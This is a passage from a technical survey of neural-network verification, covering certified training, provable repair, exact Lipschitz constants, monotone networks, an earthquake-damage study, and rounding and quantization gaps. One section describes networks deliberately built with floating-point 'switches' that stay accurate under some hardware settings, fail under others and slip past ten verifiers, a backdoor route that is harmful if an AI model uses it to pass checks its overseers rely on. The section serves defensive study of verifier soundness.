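Certified training usually concerns robustness around individual examples. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) trains models to obey rules of the form "if the input satisfies Q, the output satisfies R". An ordinary network of any size turns the input into a list of numbers. Two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and the network clips any number outside its limits. A final linear layer turns the clipped numbers into the output.

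A verifier can then ignore the large network and check the rule for every list of numbers within the limits. If the limits are linear functions of the input and the rule consists of linear inequalities, this takes polynomial time. The check is sound, but it is incomplete because it may fail on a list that no input produces.

Suppose the final layer takes two clipped numbers, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 1, and outputs 2z₁ + z₂ + 0.5. The output must not exceed 3, but the list (1, 1) gives 3.5. SMLE then makes the smallest change to the final layer that corrects this, lowering both weights and the bias by 1/6. The output at (1, 1) is now 3, the highest for any allowed list.

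SMLE makes one such correction after each training step. When training ends, it repeats the search and correction until the search finds no violation, which proves the rule for every input. If it reaches its iteration limit first, it keeps the latest weights, but the rule may not hold for every input. All the models in Francobaldi and Lombardi's experiments passed the final check. They took about twice as long to run as plain networks. On one classification task, correcting each output at run time took up to about 8,000 times as long as running a plain network.

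### Repairing a finished network

Provable repair starts from a trained network that breaks a rule and changes its weights until the rule holds. In the earlier retraining example, moving the weight on ReLU(x − 1) to −0.9 broke the rule that f never exceeds 3. To repair f, one can keep the hidden nodes fixed and look for new output weights a and b:

f(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

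For any a and b, the graph is straight from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, so f stays at or below 3 everywhere if it does at 0, 1 and 2. This requires only a ≤ 3 and 2a + b ≤ 3. The closest weights to 2 and −0.9 that satisfy both conditions are 1.96 and −0.92. This repair also changes outputs that were already acceptable, such as f(1), which falls from 2 to 1.96.

If the optimizer stops early, the rule is guaranteed only if the weights already satisfy both inequalities, and even then the change may be larger than necessary. With many inputs, the region can have too many pieces and corners to list, and changing earlier layers also moves the bends. An alternative is to correct counterexamples one at a time and rerun a verifier after each correction. Stopping that process early fixes only the counterexamples found so far.

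*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a way to avoid this risk. The method applies interval arithmetic to the weights to bound the loss of every model in a chosen set. Training can then end at any model in the set without losing the guarantee.

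## What happens when the same property is sought by both routes?

Researchers have used both routes for two properties, a bounded Lipschitz constant and monotonicity, sometimes on the same data. These cases allow a fairer comparison of the routes' drawbacks than comparing, say, an orthogonal image classifier with a verified collision-avoidance network.

### Computing a Lipschitz constant exactly

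If a network was trained without a Lipschitz constraint, the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants may be far above the network's true constant. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes the exact constant of any piecewise-linear network.

On each piece, the network is a linear map plus a constant, and its Lipschitz constant there is the norm of that map's matrix. The constant of the whole network is the largest of these norms. Listing all the pieces would take too long, so ExLipBaB uses branch and bound. Take the function

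g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x),

which is flat between 0 and 1 and has slope 1 everywhere else. Each layer has norm √2, so the layerwise bound is 2. Branch and bound does better:

1. Each ReLU adds 1 to the slope when it is on. If either could be on or off, the slope is at most 2.
2. Where x is above 1, ReLU(x − 1) is on and ReLU(−x) is off. The slope is exactly 1, so the constant is at least 1.
3. Where x is below 1, ReLU(x − 1) is off, so the slope is at most 1. This part cannot raise the maximum, and the search ends with a constant of 1.

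In a larger network, the search always splits the part with the highest upper bound. If an engineer stops the search early, it still returns lower and upper bounds on the constant.

Splittgerber tried this on small networks trained without any Lipschitz constraint. Some learned the absolute value function |x|, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. Others learned from standard datasets, for example to estimate the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements. The constants in the table are for Euclidean distance, and those for |x| are averages over 20 training runs.

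| Task | Activation function | Layerwise bound | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | ReLU | 3.12 | 1.15 | 0.03 seconds |
| Absolute value | GroupSort | 1.62 | 1.01 | 0.03 seconds |
| Abalone, 32 hidden nodes | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 32 hidden nodes | MaxMin | 10.41 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
| Wine quality, 24 hidden nodes | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
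| Wine quality, 24 hidden nodes | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.79 | 2 seconds |
| Bicycle rentals, 44 hidden nodes | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 11 hours |

For the absolute value, the layerwise bound was 2.7 times the true constant with ReLU and 1.6 times with GroupSort. This fits the earlier result that ReLU layers cannot express |x| within a layerwise limit of 1. On the abalone data, ReLU had the tighter bound, with a ratio of 1.3 compared with 2.3 for MaxMin, but on the wine data ReLU's bound was again the looser one. So the activation function alone does not determine how loose the bound is. Sorting lets a network meet a layerwise limit without losing slope, but ordinary training does not push it to do so.

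The two abalone networks were equally accurate. Their layerwise bounds suggest that the ReLU network is about 1.4 times as sensitive as the MaxMin network, but their exact constants show that it is 2.5 times as sensitive. Certified radii are inversely proportional to the constant, so using the exact constant instead of the layerwise bound makes every radius for the MaxMin network 2.3 times larger without changing its weights.

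Exact computation becomes impractical at around 45 hidden nodes. ExLipBaB had not finished after 12 hours on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 24 nodes, or after 24 hours on a MaxMin network with layers of 20, 16 and 8. Both have fewer than 1,000 weights and biases, whereas the 1-Lipschitz image classifiers have millions. The limit varies between networks, and a MaxMin network with two layers of 24 nodes took about six minutes. Restricting each of its inputs to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut this to five seconds and lowered the constant from 4.23 to 3.32, but the lower figure is valid only for inputs in that range.

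LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming to compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, is a compromise between speed and precision. It gave 11.22 for the abalone ReLU network, almost the exact value, but 8.83 for the MaxMin network, nearly twice the exact value. For the bicycle network it returned 5,895, which is below the true constant of 10,802 and so can't be an upper bound. The numerical calculation had failed, and certified radii based on that figure would be 1.8 times as large as they should be.

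### Robustness scores for different distances

A Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures distance. Compare these two models:

p(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ and q(x₁, x₂) = 1.5x₁.

In Euclidean distance, p has a constant of √2, or about 1.41, and q has a constant of 1.5, so p is less sensitive. If changes are instead measured by their largest coordinate, p has a constant of 2 and q still has 1.5, so q is less sensitive.

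For the same reason, one cannot rank LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, against AD-CERT's 65.1% at 2/255 in the maximum norm. Converting the radii does not help, because a certificate in either distance guarantees a radius in the other that is too small for a useful comparison. SortNet, which is robust by design, can be compared fairly with AD-CERT because both have scores in the maximum norm.

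The choice of distance can also make a design more restrictive than necessary. The monotone design described earlier, from *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023), adds λx₁ + λx₂ to a Lipschitz-bounded network. The network must have a slope of −λ in both inputs for the sum to be flat in both at once, which gives a gradient of length √2·λ. A Euclidean limit of λ would rule that out, although the sum would be monotone. The design therefore limits each slope separately, which corresponds to measuring input changes by the sum of their absolute values.

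### Monotone networks, checked or built

Networks with nonnegative weights had a reputation for being inaccurate, so Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, left the weights free and checked monotonicity afterwards. Their training loss penalises negative slopes at 1,024 random points, drawn afresh at each step. After training, a solver searches the whole input domain for the smallest slope. With one hidden layer, the slope in a given input is

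a₁w₁z₁ + a₂w₂z₂ + … + aₙwₙzₙ,

where wᵢ is the weight from that input into node i, aᵢ is the weight out of the node, and zᵢ is 1 if the node is on and 0 if it is off. This is a mixed-integer program with one on-off variable per node. If the smallest slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues multiply the weight of the penalty by 10 and train again.

The original penalty was not enough by itself, because it always left the smallest slope slightly below zero and had to be adjusted with a small constant. Spot checks can also mislead. One dataset, COMPAS, covers 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The predicted risk should never fall as any of four features rises, such as the number of earlier convictions. For one person, a trained network's score met this requirement when each feature varied separately,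 but lowering several of them together raised the score.

Checking a network with one hidden layer of 100 nodes took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Depth is a bigger problem because the slope of a deeper network is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path counts only if all its nodes are on. Three hidden layers of 20 nodes each have 8,000 paths, each needing its own variable, and Liu and colleagues judged this too much for current solvers to handle in an hour.

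They therefore cut deep networks into blocks with one hidden layer each and trained every block to be monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but it brings back a design constraint, because a network can be monotone even when its blocks are not. For example, two blocks that each compute −x give x when combined, but the blockwise check rejects both. The constraint is still much milder than requiring nonnegative weights. In four networks that passed, between 28% and 43% of the paths had a negative product of weights, so a check of signs would have rejected all four.

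The certified networks were more accurate than the monotone designs of the time, but later designs caught up. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, used the mixture of activation functions described earlier. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, removed the constraint on signs altogether. Their layer splits its weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, and computes

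W⁺·ReLU(x) + W⁻·ReLU(−x) + b.

ReLU(−x) never increases as x increases, so multiplying it by a negative weight gives a function that never decreases. Every choice of weights therefore gives a monotone layer, and training can proceed as usual.

| Network | Source of monotonicity | COMPAS accuracy (%) | Loan default accuracy (%) | Blog comment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative weights, 2020 | design | 67.3 | 65.1 | 0.168 |
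| Liu and colleagues | verification | 68.8 | 65.2 | 0.158 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | design | 69.2 | 65.3 | 0.154 |
| Nolte and colleagues | design | 69.3 | 65.4 | 0.160 |
| Nonnegative weights with sigmoids, 2025 | design | 69.3 | 65.2 | 0.154 |
| Sartor and colleagues | design | 69.5 | 65.4 | 0.149 |

The differences in accuracy are small. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so half a percentage point is about six people. The networks vary much more in size. On COMPAS, the certified network has 23,112 parameters, Runje and Shankaranarayana's has 2,317, and Nolte and colleagues' has 37. Plain nonnegative weights did much better in the 2025 comparison than in 2020, which suggests that their poor early results had more to do with the activation functions and training than with the constraint.

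Theory also favours building monotonicity in. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as certifying robustness. Checking a sigmoid network is at least as hard as deciding "for all" statements about real-number arithmetic. But checking the signs of the weights is trivial for both kinds of network. The resulting guarantee also holds for every possible input, whereas the solver's proof covers only the box of inputs that the engineer specified.

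### Decision trees and earthquakes

The design of the monotone networks guarantees exactly the property that the engineer wants, but in a study of earthquake damage, the design guarantees only part of the desired property. During some earthquakes, wet soil liquefies and the ground slides sideways towards a riverbank or other open face, which is called lateral spreading. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained models to predict lateral spreading from four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open face, slope, and strength of shaking. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand.

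The models are sums of decision trees or similar step functions instead of neural networks. XGBoost adds up the outputs of 100 trees, each of which asks a series of questions such as "is the shaking below 0.42 g?" An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features. Both divide the input domain into finitely many boxes with a constant score in each, so an SMT solver can decide any of these four specifications exactly:

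- A: If groundwater is more than 5 metres down, the model never predicts spreading.
- B: Stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- C: More than 2.5 km from an open face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model never predicts spreading.
- D: The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar included D to see whether violations of C persist on the safest ground.

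| Model | Test accuracy (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5 | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, monotone in three features | 69.3 | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1 | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5 | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2 | violated | proved | proved | proved |

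Kumar calls this a verify-fix-verify loop. An engineer trains a model for accuracy, uses the solver to find counterexamples, adds constraints that address them, and runs the solver again. Without the second check, an engineer could easily have assumed the monotone XGBoost model was safe. Monotone constraints guarantee that deeper groundwater never raises the score, but not that the score is below zero at a depth of 5 metres. Even the fully constrained EBM predicted spreading, with a probability of 50.3%, at a site with groundwater 5.003 metres down.

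Some counterexamples matter more than others. Raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g at one site lowered the unconstrained XGBoost model's score, which contradicts basic soil dynamics. The model also violated A at every depth limit Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres, and in one case predicted spreading with 91% confidence at a depth of 5.65 metres. An engineer who inspected that prediction with SHAP, a popular method for attributing a prediction to the input features, would have seen groundwater ranked last and probably noticed nothing wrong.

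The violation of C, by contrast, occurs only between 2.500 and 2.505 km from an open face, and moving the limit by a few metres might remove it. A grid of 1.6 billion test points missed this 5-metre strip because neighbouring points were about 17 metres apart along the distance axis, whereas the solver found it in 0.19 seconds.

Most proofs on XGBoost took under a second, while one on an EBM took 22 minutes. Proving B directly for the monotone XGBoost model, by comparing two copies of it, took eight minutes. Checking its 100 trees one by one took 0.6 seconds, and this is sufficient because a sum of monotone trees is monotone. The shortcut works here because the training constraint makes every tree monotone. It could fail on an unconstrained model in which some trees compensate for others.

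The models that complied were much less accurate. Across 33 variants, the unconstrained models scored between 74.0% and 84.2%, and the monotone ones scored between 67.2% and 70.5%. Since 58% of the sites had no spreading, a model that always predicted no spreading would score about 58%. Part of the gap may be due to the four features leaving out soil type, since patterns in the shaking data could be acting as a proxy for it.

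Most of the accuracy loss comes from B. Making the EBM monotone in shaking lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining the other three features lowered it by only 3.3 more. Those three constraints may be unnecessary, because A, C and D each restrict the answer at a single input, so a final layer can enforce them. An engineer could take the EBM that is monotone in shaking and cap its score at zero wherever A or C forbids a prediction of spreading. The capped model would satisfy A, C and D by design. It would still satisfy B, because stronger shaking can remove the cap but never impose it. In C's region the cap would reduce accuracy little or not at all on the available data, since only four training sites lie there and none had spreading. Kumar mentions limiting the output in this way as a possible extension but did not test it.

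### Comparing the costs

| | Built into the design | Proved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | special layers or limits on weights, then one training run | ordinary layers, but often a penalty and repeated runs |
| Proof time | almost none | from under a second to many hours, with no guarantee of finishing |
| Accuracy | may fall, because the constraint excludes some good models | unaffected by the proof, but may fall when engineers repair a violation |
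| After retraining | check the constraint again | repeat the whole proof |
| On failure | a broken constraint, or a poor fit to the data | a counterexample, or no answer |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. Building in monotonicity caused no measurable loss on COMPAS, but a loss of about 10 points or more in the earthquake study. In both cases the constraint matched something experts believed about the world, so expert belief alone does not predict the loss. Training one model with the constraint and one without is an easy way to measure it.

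Computation adds up in the loop that Liu and colleagues used, because each failed check leads to another full training run and another proof. A method called COMET, as Nolte and colleagues describe it, instead calls an SMT solver while the model is in use and corrects any answer that would break monotonicity, so every prediction has to wait for the solver.

The routes also differ in what an engineer learns from errors. If Kumar had trained only monotone models, they would have been about 70% accurate, with no explanation why. Verifying the unconstrained models first showed where they had learned physically wrong relationships from the data, mostly in regions with few sites. A design constraint prevents that error but does not show that the data would lead to it, so the engineer may never learn that those regions need more data.

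### Building in one property to prove another

A built-in property can also make a later proof much shorter. For example, the network f from the opening section can be written with weights that are all −1, which makes it monotone by design. Running it once, at x = 2, then proves that it never exceeds 3 for x between 0 and 2, without bounding lines. If a monotone network has many inputs, running it at the lowest and highest corners of a box gives the exact range of its output over that box. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) likewise uses networks with constrained signs to avoid pushing whole sets of inputs through the layers.

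Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the idea to systems that change over time, such as road traffic. To prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state when they have only a simulator, they train a network B, called a barrier certificate, that gives each state a number. B must be below a chosen threshold at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state, and no step of the system may take B from below the threshold to above it. If these conditions hold, the system can never become unsafe.

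Checking the condition on steps normally requires a dense sample of states, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But suppose that B is monotone by design and that the system is monotone too, as when more cars on a road now mean at least as many later. Write F(x) for the state that follows x under the strongest disturbance. For every state x in a box with highest corner v,

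B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(v)).

One simulator run at v therefore covers the whole box. Under some assumptions about how the boxes divide the space, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Other methods failed to converge or ran out of memory on these networks.

The proof requires that any state higher than an unsafe one is also unsafe, which holds for congestion but not for every hazard. It also assumes, from physical knowledge, that the system is monotone. The design guarantees that B is monotone, but if the real system is not, a corner could pass the check while a state inside its box leads to an unsafe state.

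## Does the proof hold for the system that is deployed?

Nearly every proof described so far assumes that the model computes with real numbers, in addition to any assumptions about the outside world, such as that road traffic is monotone. But a deployed model rounds almost every intermediate result. Engineers may also have converted its weights to a coarser format, and its inputs come from sensors instead of a test set.

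### Programs that round

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. Just above 1 it is about 0.0000001, but near a million it is 0.0625.

Suppose a program computes (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000. It returns 0.25 for x = 0.28 and 0.3125 for x = 0.29. The exact function is x, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but rounding has turned a difference of 0.01 into one of 0.0625. Two inputs on either side of the point where the rounding switches give outputs 0.0625 apart however close the inputs are, so the program has no finite Lipschitz constant.

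The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

### Errors in a robustness certifier

A short program, the certifier, produces a Lipschitz certificate by bounding the network's Lipschitz constant and comparing each answer's margin with that bound. The program can be wrong even when the theorem behind the certificate is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable errors in a certifier that Leino and colleagues published.

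To demonstrate one of them, they trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust. It reached 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved every weight in the second-to-last layer and doubled every weight in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's answers and the product of its layers' norms stay the same.

The certifier nevertheless began to compute very small Lipschitz constants. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust to any change of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance. Tobler and colleagues found a change within that distance that altered a certified answer for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

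The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. The certifier had to rescale a vector to length 1 repeatedly, and its code divided by the length plus 10⁻⁹. The addition makes no difference with ordinary weights, but when the weights are tiny it is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm shrinks with it.

Another mistake made the certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal, at every distance, even though such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. The remaining error came from rounding, which made the computed Lipschitz constant 0 for extremely small weights, so the certifier approved everything.

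### Bounding a norm from the correct side

Even without the faulty rescaling, the certifier estimated norms by power iteration, which is unsuitable for a proof because it can underestimate them. For a matrix W, power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which W stretches the current v. Since W stretches no vector by more than its norm, the estimate approaches the norm from below and is too low if the iteration stops early.

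Gram iteration approaches a matrix's largest singular value from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value and makes the largest dominate the sum. After n steps, taking the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the original matrix's largest singular value.

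For example, suppose W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is exactly 2, and power iteration starts from v = (1, 4).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.085 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.581 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.955 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.997 | 2.000002 |

A smaller norm estimate gives a larger certified radius, so a certifier that stopped power iteration after one step would make every radius about a quarter too large. Stopping Gram iteration early makes the radii too small, which loses some valid certificates but never produces a false one. Power iteration can also fail completely, because if v starts at (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 no matter how many steps are run.

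Tobler and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against a mathematical specification, to write a new certifier that uses Gram iteration. Their specification says that the program certifies an answer only if no input within the given distance changes it. The program computes with exact fractions and adds a bound on the error wherever it shortens them to 16 decimal places. Dafny checked all of this, taking a few standard facts about matrices as axioms.

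The stricter method certified only slightly fewer images. On a robustly trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.30 percentage points. Bounding the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, but this is needed only once per network. After that, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds.

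### Rounding in the network

The Dafny proof covers the certifier's arithmetic but still treats the network as a function on real numbers. A Lipschitz bound usually overstates how much the scores can change, but Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this margin does not always cover the network's rounding errors.

For each of the three networks from the Dafny study, Murray found pairs of images that prove a certificate false, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally certify, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates. Murray then added a bias of a million to every node in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer, much like the program at the start of this section. This left the Lipschitz constant unchanged,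 so the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the certificates were false at the standard distance of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a similar change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

The remedy is to require a larger margin. Murray's certifier computes a bound E on how far rounding can move the margin, for every input within distance ε, and certifies an answer only if

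margin > Lε + E,

where L bounds how fast the margin can change. It can estimate E from worst-case sizes of the values in each layer, or tighten it by running the network in 64-bit precision and measuring those sizes. The table gives certified robust accuracy in percent for 32-bit networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset.

| Dataset | Distance | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case sizes | Measured sizes |
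|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

The correction reduces certification most on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the change being certified. Rounding errors grow with the size of the values, while the term Lε grows only with ε. The correction does not reduce certification in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic Murray's certifier cannot certify any images. The theorems have machine-checked proofs, but the Python program that applies them has no such proof, so it could still contain the kind of mistake that Tobler and colleagues found.

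Low-precision training can also push a layer's norm above its designed value. Developers often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits, to save memory and time. The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which the Cayley map produced earlier, has norm 1. In bfloat16 its entries become 0.6016 and 0.8008 in size, which raises the norm to about 1.0016. Fifty such layers could magnify a change by 8% more than the design allows. Hu and colleagues report that their large LipNeXt networks train stably in low precision, but stable training does not bound the norms. Before anyone relies on L = 1, a program has to use higher precision to bound the norms of the stored matrices.

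Monotonicity can survive rounding much better. If a ≤ b, then a never rounds to a larger number than b does, so rounded addition, rounded multiplication by a nonnegative weight and ReLU are all nondecreasing. A network with nonnegative weights therefore stays exactly monotone in floating point, provided that the operations always run in the same order and no value overflows. The design that adds λx to a Lipschitz-bounded network can lose monotonicity, because it relies on the slope of λx to offset any negative slope in the network, and rounding can leave the sum slightly decreasing.

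### Networks that change with the hardware

Proofs made after training have the same gap. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that misbehave only in certain computing environments.

Researchers inserted a node that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ into a digit classifier. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the rest of the network uses this value as a switch. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Other switches responded to the order of summation, which depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together. One network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor classified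 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including several from the CROWN family, and all ten missed the precision switch and the best-hidden order switch. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network does not use it. Interval arithmetic bounds the deployed output if the environment is deterministic and the verifier copies its precision, rounding and order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

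These switches do not arise by accident, and Murray's search found nothing wrong with the unmodified networks at normal distances. Although rounding leaves a gap in the proof, it is therefore not a likely cause of failure in a network that engineers trained themselves. But a network downloaded from a stranger could contain a backdoor that exploits rounding to pass verification.

Some verifiers account for rounding. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic, whereas Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume real numbers. Murray also counts DeepPoly, an older bound-propagation method, as sound for floating-point execution, yet it missed both of those switches. A claim of floating-point soundness probably needs to state the precision and order of operations it covers. Accounting for rounding can also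 greatly reduce how much a verifier can prove. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% when it allowed for 32-bit rounding, even though that calculation left out some of the rounding.

Rounding also makes it unclear what counts as a counterexample. A verifier may find an input that slightly violates a property, but another program may run the same network on that input and find no violation. For the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues ran every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

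### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave on SoundnessBench to a bug in auto_LiRPA, a software library that both verifiers used to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean, handled only windows that move by their own width. When windows overlapped, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between the two verifiers would have been poor evidence that a proof was correct, because they shared the faulty code. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect its connection to an external solver.

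A verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check, so that users don't have to trust the whole verifier. For the earlier proof that f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never exceeds 3 between 0 and 2, the verifier would record the split on the second node and the arithmetic for each case. With the node off, for instance, it would record that multiplying x ≤ 1 by 2 gives f ≤ 2. The checker confirms that the two cases cover everything and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split. In a larger proof, the splits form a tree, with a combination of inequalities at the end of each branch. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a checker, which walks through the tree, adds up multiples of inequalities and never divides. If the check fails, the property may still be true, because the error may be only in the written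 proof.

Proof size is the main difficulty. A proof that no violating input exists may need a vast number of branches. Short proofs for every true property would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that writing proofs uses much more memory and forces verifiers to switch off some optimizations. Its method proves the property for a simplified network, then separately proves that the simplified network's outputs include all those of the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks the proofs instead, adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

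A checker can itself have a machine-checked proof of correctness. The theorem prover Imandra has such a checker, which can import proofs from Marabou, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean and uses the same definition to run a network and to check certificates produced outside Lean. Most verifiers still provide no proof, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a long-term goal for the competition. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier's code, but the rounding gap remains if the proof describes the network in exact arithmetic.

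### Quantization

Engineers often quantize a network before deploying it, storing its weights, and often its intermediate values, as small integers multiplied by a scale factor. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which rounds each value to the nearest representable value.

Suppose the two output weights of f are 2 and −1 and the scale is 0.3. Quantization rounds the weights to the nearest multiples of the scale, which are 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and −3 × 0.3 = −0.9. At x = 2, the quantized network gives 2 × 2.1 − 0.9 = 3.3, which exceeds the limit of 3 that the original network obeyed. Like retraining, quantization changes the numbers that an a posteriori proof relies on. Whether a design constraint survives quantization depends on what it constrains.

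| Property and source of the proof | Effect of quantization | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, from the signs of the weights | no sign reverses, though a weight may become 0 | read the signs |
| Lipschitz bound, from orthogonal matrices | a norm may rise above 1 | bound the norms and the rounding error |
| Rule about outputs, from a final layer | the layer's own arithmetic may overshoot the limit | tighten the limit slightly, or keep that layer in high precision |
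| Any property, from a verifier | the proof no longer applies | verify the quantized network, or bound its difference from the original |

Bounding the difference between the original and quantized networks can be much easier than writing a new proof. In the example, quantization adds 0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 0.3, to the output. Combined with the old proof that f ≤ 3, this shows that the quantized network's output never exceeds 3.3, which would be enough if the limit were 3.5. This works only if the original proof left enough margin to cover the difference. The calculation must also include the rounding that happens while the quantized network runs.

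The alternative is to verify the quantized network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) treats this as a separate family of problems, distinguished by the arithmetic and by the language used to state the property. Unlike floating-point numbers, integers give the same sum in any order if nothing overflows, so a switch that detects the order of summation cannot work. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers, as a possible route to proofs about deployed networks.

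### Was it the right property?

A proof can be free of all these faults and still cover the wrong inputs. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels might have a black left half and a white right half. If the camera turns slightly and the edge moves by one pixel, 32 pixels change from black to white in all three colours. The Euclidean distance between the two images is √96, or about 9.8, which is roughly 70 times the usual certified radius of 36/255. A person would hardly see the difference, but the certificate doesn't cover it. Enlarging the radius to 9.8 would not help, because the certificate would then also cover changes that turn the picture into something else.

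Researchers have tried to state properties closer to real conditions. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark, the inputs are the views a camera would have after a small movement in a room. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera probably moves further than that from vibration alone. The benchmark also lets each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest values across those views, so the verifier has to prove the property for many images that no camera position could produce.

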